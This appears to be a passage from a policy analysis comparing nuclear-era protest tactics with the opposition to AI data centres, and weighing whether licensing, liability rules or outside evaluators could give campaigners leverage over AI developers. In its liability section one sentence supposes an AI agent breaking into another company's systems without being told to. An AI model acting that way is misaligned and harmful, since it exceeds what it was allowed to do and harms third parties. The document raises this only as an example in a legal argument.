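In Box Elder County, Utah, the dispute was about water. The investor Kevin O'Leary and his partners want to build Stratos, a data-centre project on 40,000 acres of ranchland near the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The developers plan to use water rights that already belong to the land and say that the project would consume less water than farming did. More than 3,700 people filed protests with the state's Division of Water Rights. County commissioners approved the project after a heated meeting in which one of them told the crowd to "grow up". By June 2026 opponents were trying to reverse the approval through a referendum.

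The county is deeply conservative, and almost 80 per cent of its voters chose Donald Trump in 2024. The same month, voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres, according to Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*.

A local vote doesn't always stop a project. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks, as Fortune reported. Other votes impose conditions. Port Washington, Wisconsin, now requires voters to approve tax incentives, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

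Opponents of data centres have done far better at the ballot box than opponents of reactors did. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's count of 47 local measures decided by 4 November 2026, and voters chose tighter controls in 46 of them. Before Sacramento voted to close Rancho Seco in 1989, opponents of nuclear power had lost fifteen American referendums. One reason may be that many data-centre votes concern projects that developers haven't started, so voters have less to give up.

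The largest electoral victory was in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa won the governorship in November after promising a complete pause on new projects. Shares in AI and data-centre companies fell sharply. The race resembles Hugh Gallen's 1978 campaign against the charges for Seabrook. But Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) casts doubt on whether data centres changed many votes nationally. Democrats used the issue widely in attack ads, so its prominence partly reflects their choice of message.

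### Who pays for new power plants and lines

A large data centre may need new power lines, substations and generating plants. A utility builds these before it knows how much electricity the data centre will use. If the developer cancels the project, other customers may have to pay for equipment they don't need. The fight over construction work in progress (CWIP) involved the same question of risk, since customers faced charges for reactors that might never run.

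There is a serious danger of building for demand that doesn't exist. By April 2026 the operator of the main Texas grid had requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, almost five times the grid's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand there "phantom". Speculative requests slowed after the state required developers to show that they controlled a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and agree to cut their use when the grid needs it. Utilities in the early 1970s also planned for demand that never arrived, but they relied mostly on their own forecasts.

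A tariff for large users deals with part of the problem by making data centres pay for the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. In July 2025 Ohio's public utility commission approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above a certain size must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for a data centre that reserves 500 megawatts, and must collect $120 million a year to recover the money. The table uses these invented numbers to compare a charge based on use with an 85 per cent minimum.

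| What the data centre does | Charge based on use | 85 per cent minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses 500 megawatts | It pays $120 million. | It pays $120 million. |
| Uses 300 megawatts | It pays $72 million and other customers pay $48 million. | It pays $102 million and other customers pay $18 million. |
| Never opens | Other customers pay $120 million. | It pays $102 million and other customers pay $18 million. |

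The last line holds only if the developer can still pay, so a utility may also need a deposit or a guarantee from the developer's parent company. Other customers could also remain liable for the equipment after the contract ends.

These tariffs put the risk on the large customer, whereas New Hampshire's ban on CWIP put it on the utility's investors. They are also much less likely to stop construction. Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centres, told Gioino that computing can be worth 20 to 100 times as much as the electricity it uses. If that is roughly right, a developer will usually accept a higher power bill. The industry's trade group already says its members should pay their fair share of power costs.

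City Journal, a conservative magazine, disputes that data centres caused the recent rise in electricity rates, because most of the largest ones are still under construction. It attributes the rise to spending on the move to cleaner energy. This is a reasonable point about past bills, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the equipment that utilities are building now. The magazine also warns that companies will leave the public grid if regulators charge them too much. Project Jupiter and Stratos both plan to generate their own power, though Jupiter's delays suggest that doing so isn't easy.

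### The national moratorium bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt construction of new data centres above 20 megawatts nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Most local moratoriums give officials time to write rules on land, water and power. The national bill would instead use construction as leverage to get laws on AI itself. Ocasio-Cortez said the country needed a framework to address "the existential harm AI poses to our society".

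The bill has a close precedent in California's 1976 moratorium on reactors, which also made construction depend on federal action, in that case on nuclear waste. The country still has no permanent waste site, which shows that a temporary halt can last for decades. Congress could meet the AI bill's condition by passing a law, but its members might disagree for years about what counts as comprehensive.

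### Seabrook as a warning

Alex Pfeiffer, a former White House official under President Trump, compares data centres with Seabrook in the Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* (2026). He argues that the Clamshell Alliance failed to stop the plant but that its side "won the war" because American utilities stopped ordering reactors. Suppliers and skilled workers then left the industry. He expects moratoriums to have the same effect on data centres while China keeps building.

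The reactor figures he gives are mostly sound, but his figure for data centres is not:

| Pfeiffer's claim | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974. | The Energy Information Administration counted 28 in 1974 and 41 in 1973. |
| The last order came in 1978. | The agency's count agrees. |
| Utilities cancelled 67 reactors in under a decade after Three Mile Island. | This is plausible, since the agency counted 48 from 1979 to 1982 alone. |
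| Utilities ordered 253 reactors and abandoned nearly half. | The agency counted 251 orders, and other counts also put cancellations at about half. |
| Half of the data centres planned for 2026 have been delayed or cancelled. | This misstates a forecast about possible delays. |

The last claim goes back to a report by the data firm Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 "could face delays". The causes included shortages of power and equipment as well as opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that the underlying data relied heavily on early announcements, many of them for projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

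By Pfeiffer's own dates, utilities stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Weak demand and a shortage of money did more than opponents to end the orders.

Demand for data centres is much stronger. The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, mostly on AI and data centres, and Park says customers often book computing capacity three years before a site opens. If that demand collapsed, opponents might stop projects that were already weak, as they probably did with some reactors.

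Pfeiffer's point about lost skills is stronger. An industry that builds nothing for decades will lose the skills to build. But a local moratorium usually lasts months, and construction companies can work elsewhere in the meantime. The argument would apply better to a long national moratorium.

City Journal makes a similar comparison but overstates it by calling the anti-nuclear movement the only resistance movement that ever halted a technology's expansion. Harrison, for example, gives protesters a good deal of credit for Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops.

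### Other precedents

Organisers tend to compare data centres with fossil-fuel projects. Jane Kleeb, who helped lead the campaign against the Keystone XL oil pipeline in Nebraska, now works with opponents of data centres. In Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics*, she says the pipeline coalition took years to build, while the new opposition has grown much faster. Campaigners defeated Keystone XL, but most fossil-fuel development continued. States generally responded with stricter rules and sometimes higher taxes.

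Alex Beauchamp of the group Food and Water Watch compares the campaigns against data centres to those against fracking, a method of extracting gas by pumping water into rock at high pressure. He expected other states to follow New York's 2014 ban on fracking, but the issue became partisan, and only five states have a ban today. Many Republicans still oppose data centres, though Beauchamp fears that this issue could become partisan too.

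Zweifel-Keegan draws an older precedent from *Powerline*, a book by Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone about Minnesota farmers who fought high-voltage lines across their land. The farmers began with town meetings and official complaints. After concluding that regulators had already sided with the industry, some of them toppled transmission towers and shot out thousands of glass insulators. They delayed the lines for years. Organised opponents of data centres have not adopted such tactics, but in April someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's house and left a note opposing data centres.

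Zweifel-Keegan also cites Richard White's history of the transcontinental railroads, which companies built far ahead of demand with borrowed money and political favours. Many of the companies failed. If the comparison holds, the greatest threat to data centres would be their own investors' mistakes, much as the decision to keep building Seabrook hurt the plant's main owner most.

Lowther, an energy lawyer, describes three cases with different results. Congress blocked a plan to import Soviet gas over human rights, landowners delayed the Iroquois gas pipeline for six years without stopping it, and a California agency rejected a desalination plant that the governor supported. Lowther concludes that nobody should confidently predict the outcome for AI.

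So far, these comparisons fit the evidence better than Pfeiffer's does, because opponents have stopped many projects without stopping the industry. But Keystone XL, fracking bans and power lines all concerned industries that could build elsewhere. A pause in Texas, or in several large states at once, would make it harder for data centre developers to do the same.

### Effects on the supply of computing

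By the best available measure, campaigns against data centres had little effect on supply up to mid-2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues forecast companies' year-end capacity using local filings and satellite images. Over the six months to June, their North American forecast changed by about 1 per cent for data centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for those built to rent out. They explain that opponents mostly stop projects that don't yet have financing, equipment or a grid connection.

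SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to the industry, though that also gives it a reason to get them right. A bigger limitation is that the figures are for 2026, and many of the abandoned projects would not have opened until 2028 or later. The forecast also came before the pauses in New York and Texas. Heatmap cites an estimate that Hinojosa's plan could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of proposed capacity, although much of that may be phantom too.

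Dollar totals can exaggerate the effect. Heatmap's $260 billion of cancellations equals almost a third of the $800 billion that technology companies will spend this year, but it covers the full cost of projects that would have taken several years to build. Power is a better measure. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reported that the 25 projects cancelled that year would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4 per cent of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035.

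A rough calculation shows what such a loss would mean in time. Gioino cites a projection that American data-centre demand will grow from 80 to 150 gigawatts between 2025 and 2028. If supply grew at the same rate, a permanent loss of 5 per cent would set it back by about three months:

*3 years × ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(150 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.24 years*

The delay would be shorter if developers built some of the lost capacity elsewhere. Park says that developers move when a community turns them away. The delay could be longer if the campaigns frightened investors. The investment bank Jefferies has told clients that cancellations are "sapping confidence" among investors.

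Nobody seems to have measured whether delays to data centres change which models companies train. A developer short of computers might train its next model on schedule and serve fewer customers, or it might cut safety research, which also needs computers. A shortage that affected only some developers would help their rivals. A shortage could slow the development of new models and give governments more time to write rules if it affected all developers, but it would have to be much larger than anything SemiAnalysis found.

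A zoning refusal also can't control how a company tests a model or when it releases it. Residents who block a data centre over its water use have no reason to ask for such controls. Campaigners who want safer models need to make safety a condition of the permit, as the national bill tries to do, or use the delay to win that demand elsewhere.

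## How an AI company's need for permits and money differs from a utility's

A utility needed federal licences, state approval and years of outside finance before it could sell any electricity from a reactor. In the United States, an AI developer can release a new model without a licence, and can sell its existing models while it works on the next one. Many of the campaigners' methods exploited needs that AI developers don't have, or won't have unless lawmakers create them.

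| Point of comparison | Utility building a reactor | AI developer | Does the campaigners' method carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Two federal licences, with public hearings | No licence for a model | Needs a new law |
| Prices | A state commission sets them | The developer sets them | Fails |
| Outside investors | Essential, often for one plant | Important, but spread over many projects | Partly |
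| Place | One fixed site | Several sites, and models that anyone with the files can copy | Only against individual buildings |
| Time | About ten years | Months for a model | Needs a new law |
| Liability | Capped by law | No special cap | Needs a new law to go far |
| Inspection | Government inspectors at the plant | Evaluators whom the company invites | Needs a new law |

### Permission to release a model

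In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking developers to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). OpenAI said that week it would comply.

The review may be less voluntary than it sounds. Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. A developer might well hesitate to release a model over the objections of a government that is also its customer.

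Even if the review works like a licence, campaigners can't take part in it. The White House finalised the review's rules in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October Conner still couldn't tell which models they covered. Opponents of an AI model had no way to learn what the government was checking, whereas intervenors could question a utility's witnesses.

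State law adds some duties for AI developers but doesn't require them to get a licence. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish documents about their safety practices and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The law also gives developers a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state. Campaigners can use the published documents to embarrass a company that ignores its promises, but not to stop a release.

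### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
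| Main control | The government must approve a model before release | The government can block a model but sets no binding safety standards | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The difference between a licence and a power to block matters to campaigners because it affects whether an unanswered question delays a project. A company that needs a licence has to wait until the regulator approves, so an unanswered question holds it up. In Cohen's study of reactor licensing, delays were longest where intervenors had raised accident risks that the regulators couldn't resolve, even though the boards rejected the arguments. If officials only have a power to block, the company can go ahead until one of them decides to stop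 it, so an unanswered question helps the company. Of the three bills, MONITOR is the closest to reactor licensing.

SAFE would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much it spends on the inputs to new models, and require human oversight of AI research. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which a licence for public release would miss. But apart from an emergency power to halt models, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

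Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of SAFE mentions a hearing that outsiders could join. If there is none, campaigners would have to rely on general administrative law. They could comment on proposed standards, and might be able to sue over an approval if they could show that it harmed them. These options are much weaker than the right to question a company's experts before the regulator decides.

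Campaign groups don't seem to have made hearings a priority either. In September a coalition that included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent Senate leaders its minimum demands in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws, but not for a public hearing or a right to intervene. This omission is surprising if the groups want the kind of influence reactor opponents had, though they may reasonably think a competent regulator would do more for safety than a courtroom contest.

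Any of these bills may also take a long time to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so their sponsors would have to start again. The Trump administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

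### The dispute over state laws

Federal law barred states from regulating radiation safety at nuclear plants, but they could refuse a reactor on economic grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1983. No comparable federal law on AI safety exists yet, so states are freer to regulate the risks directly. Several proposals in Congress would have taken that freedom away.

In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the pair introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the override of state laws to three specific functions, according to *Congress moves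 at tech pace*. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a different trade, which combined an override of state AI laws with a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The issue isn't settled, though. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met.

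Supporters of a federal override argue that developers can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This argument is stronger for models than it was for reactors, because a reactor operates in one state and a model is usually available in all of them. Campaign groups answer that Congress might replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They can point to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill might even have made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

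An override limited to model development would probably leave zoning, water and electricity to the states, so local campaigns against data centres could continue. But a developer might argue that a state's pause on construction was a disguised attempt to regulate AI. California's utilities made a similar argument against the state's reactor moratorium and lost, because the state could give an economic reason for it. A state could better protect a pause on data centres by justifying it in terms of the electricity grid.

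Campaigners' pressure on state governments produced New Hampshire's 1979 ban on charges for construction work in progress (CWIP), and the same tactic can produce AI safety laws now. But states do not control an AI developer's income.

### Prices, customers and investors

New Hampshire could weaken Seabrook's owner by changing what the company charged. No state commission sets the price of an AI subscription, and no rule delays a developer's return on a data centre until the building is "used and useful". A ban on charging customers for construction work in progress (CWIP) therefore has no direct counterpart for AI companies. The closest equivalent is a special electricity tariff for data centres, but a higher power bill is small compared with the value of the computing.

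The lack of regulation also has a disadvantage for AI developers. Customers who opposed a utility's reactor still had to buy its electricity, whereas an AI developer's customers can switch to a competitor, and no regulator will raise its prices to make up the loss. A boycott like the one against General Electric is therefore easier to organise against an AI developer than it would have been against Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH). But if customers move to a rival, the boycott hurts one company without slowing the technology. It makes more sense for winning a specific safety promise than for stopping development.

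AI developers also depend on skilled staff, some of whom share the campaigners' worries. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom believed the reason was "prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. Utilities had internal critics too, but reactor campaigners relied much more on regulators and customers.

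AI companies most resemble utilities in their dependence on investors. The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, mostly on AI and data centres, long before they know what the computing will earn. Utilities that built reactors made a similar bet on future demand. If investors began to doubt the forecasts, campaigners could worsen the companies' position by adding delay and political risk, as anti-nuclear campaigners probably did to some utilities.

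AI companies are much better placed than utilities to survive a mistake, however. PSNH's investment in its first Seabrook reactor reached nearly four times its annual revenue. Google and Meta have large businesses that predate their AI models, and they can spread their spending over many buildings. Developers without another business depend more on their backers, but fast growth gives those backers a reason to keep funding them. The lesson of Seabrook applies best to a company that has borrowed heavily for a single data centre and has no other income to pay the interest.

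### What a year's delay costs

The earlier reactor example assumed that a utility had spent $2 billion, financed at 12 per cent. A similar calculation for a data centre can use $16 billion, the reported cost of the project in Saline, Michigan, and assume that a permit dispute keeps the finished, fully equipped building closed for a year. It uses the same 12 per cent rate to make the two cases comparable, though a rich technology company would probably pay less.

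| | Reactor | Data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money already spent | $2 billion | $16 billion |
| Financing cost for a year at 12 per cent | $240 million | $1.92 billion |
| Average financing cost per month | $20 million | $160 million |

On this measure the data centre loses eight times as much only because it cost eight times as much. More importantly, a reactor that opens a year late can still sell electricity decades later, so the delay mostly postpones its owner's income. Computer chips lose value as better ones appear, so a data centre may never recover the income it loses in a year of standing idle.

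We can estimate that loss by assuming the data centre would use 500 megawatts all year, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That price is within Kemp and Van Doren's range for new gas plants. Park estimates that computing is worth 20 to 100 times the electricity it uses, so we multiply the electricity bill by 20 to 100 to get the value of the lost output.

*500,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.05 = $219 million of electricity a year*

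*$219 million × 20 = $4.4 billion of computing a year*

The developer would save the cost of the electricity, which leaves a loss of about $4.2 billion, or 26 per cent of what it spent on the building. This loss shouldn't be added to the financing cost, because the lost income would have paid that cost. At Park's upper figure of 100, the loss would be about $22 billion. That would mean a data centre could earn back its whole cost in about nine months, so the lower figure seems safer to use.

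A year's delay therefore costs more per dollar invested in the data centre than in the reactor, but it still wouldn't bankrupt a large company. If four companies each spent a quarter of the $800 billion, the $4.2 billion would equal about 2 per cent of one company's spending for the year.

The loss is also much smaller if the delay comes before the developer has bought its equipment. Suppose chips and other equipment make up $10 billion of the $16 billion, and their price falls by a quarter while the developer waits. The developer saves $2.5 billion, which offsets more than half of the lost income. Delay usually made a reactor more expensive, because wages, interest and safety requirements rose in the meantime. An early delay may cost an AI developer little money, though falling behind a competitor that kept building would still harm it.

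Campaigners can delay data centres as they delayed reactors, but usually only early in the project, when the developer has spent little and can look for another site. A reactor needed a second licence after the utility had finished building it, which is why the dispute over Shoreham's evacuation plan was so expensive for its owner. A data centre generally needs no second licence, and local opponents fight over zoning before construction. Disputes over a data centre's air permits and power connections sometimes come later and do more damage.

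### Place and time

Stopping the Shoreham nuclear plant also stopped the electricity it would have generated, but stopping a data centre doesn't stop a developer from training the model planned for it, because the developer can move the work to another site or country. Training may then take longer or cost more, especially if the new site has fewer chips.

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can copy them and run the model on suitable computers. Closing the original data centre after training would therefore achieve very little, and no regulator can reliably recall weights that the developer has released publicly. Campaigners against nuclear reactors had no equivalent problem. A veto on an AI model would have to come before its release, and for some dangers before the company starts using it internally.

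Utilities that applied for a construction permit in 1970 waited nearly 38 months on average, long enough for an AI developer to train and release several models. If a regulator took that long over each model, licensing would amount to a moratorium. If it kept to the 30 days in the executive order, it would have little time for a public hearing.

A workable hearing would have to be much faster than the nuclear ones or cover something that lasts longer than a single model. For example, a regulator could hold hearings on a company's general safety plan and then check each new model against it. Nuclear regulators handled a general question similarly when disputes about emergency cooling in individual licensing cases led them to set new rules for every commercial plant.

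Speed could also help campaigners, because a developer that needed approval for every major model would have to apply every few months. A utility that won its operating licence could run the reactor for decades, and opponents had few later chances to stop it. If Congress had given campaigners a right to take part in AI approvals, those who lost one case could use what they had learned in the next.

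### Liability

Reactor builders were reluctant to proceed without the extra insurance cover and liability cap that the Price-Anderson Act provided. AI developers have built their models without a special federal liability cap or a shared insurance pool, so campaigners have not been able to block them by opposing such protections.

Current proposals in Congress would make AI developers easier to sue. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties bring cases against them. SAFE would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems without being told to, for example, the victim might otherwise struggle to prove that the developer had been careless.

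Liability has some advantages over licensing for outsiders. An injured person can sue without waiting for a regulator, and a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to be careful before release. Insurers might also refuse to cover a reckless company. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. The nuclear industry's Price-Anderson pool, at more than $16 billion, only partly solves this problem. A pool for AI would guarantee victims some money, but a liability cap like the nuclear one would weaken developers' reason for caution.

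Senator Anderson won mandatory public hearings by attaching them to insurance that the nuclear industry needed, and this tactic may be more useful to campaigners than the Price-Anderson Act itself. AI developers may one day want something from Congress just as badly, such as a liability cap or a single national law in place of fifty state ones. Their critics could then demand hearings in return, with a better chance of success than when the industry needs nothing from Congress.

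### Inspectors and evaluators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began permanently stationing its own inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s. They work for the government, and a utility can't remove them for finding too many faults.

AI companies have started to give outsiders access on terms the companies set. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

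Six companies also promised the White House in September that they would accept outside audits. In early December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor and say when technical safeguards will be ready |
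| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company rules for the safeguards, and try to have independent board members check that the company is following them |

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their promises are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

These arrangements could work better than critics expect. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry's own inspectors may have done more for safety than the government's, because they understood the plants and every utility feared another accident. AI evaluators also need rare technical knowledge, and AI companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against all of them.

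The nuclear industry's inspectors supplemented a regulator that could shut a plant down. An evaluator with no such regulator behind it can only publish its concerns and hope that someone acts on them. The company also chose the evaluator and could decide not to invite it back. Schiff (2026) makes this objection in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, where he praises the idea of independent monitors but wants the law to require them at every company. SAFE would use government evaluators instead, which makes it the proposal closest to the NRC's inspectors. A California bill would also require auditors inside the largest developers, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

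More basically, nobody has yet worked out how to do all of this testing, whereas NRC inspectors could at least compare a plant with its approved design. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework and concluded that its most important requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods "that do not yet exist".

Campaigners can still use what the evaluators publish. At the Browns Ferry hearing, intervenors exposed a mistake about the control cables that the utility had not admitted. Campaigners could use a critical report from METR similarly in the press, in a lawsuit or before a state legislature. But they would depend on the evaluator to find the problem, because they couldn't question the company themselves.

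### Would a licence give campaigners much power?

Most of the leverage that campaigners lack over AI companies depends on Congress requiring developers to get a licence. The optimistic case is that a licence would help campaigners because evaluators lack reliable methods. Reactor regulators delayed permits when they weren't sure what level of accident risk was acceptable, and AI regulators would probably be even less sure. If the law made a developer wait until regulators were satisfied, campaigners could cause long delays by asking good questions, without winning a case. They would also have a public record to use against the company elsewhere.

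The same history also gives reasons for pessimism. Regulators issued some permits despite uncertainty, as they did for the reactor near Detroit, and Congress relaxed the environmental rules when power shortages threatened in 1972. As of 1982, the NRC had never refused a utility a licence. An AI regulator would face similar pressure from companies with customers waiting and from officials who worry about losing to China.

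The pessimistic case seems stronger for outright refusals, and the optimistic one for delay. Delay was enough to ruin some utilities because they were paying interest on finished plants they couldn't use. An AI developer waiting for approval of a new model would lose part of its lead and some sales, but it could keep selling its older models. It might also keep using the new model internally, unless the law covered that too.
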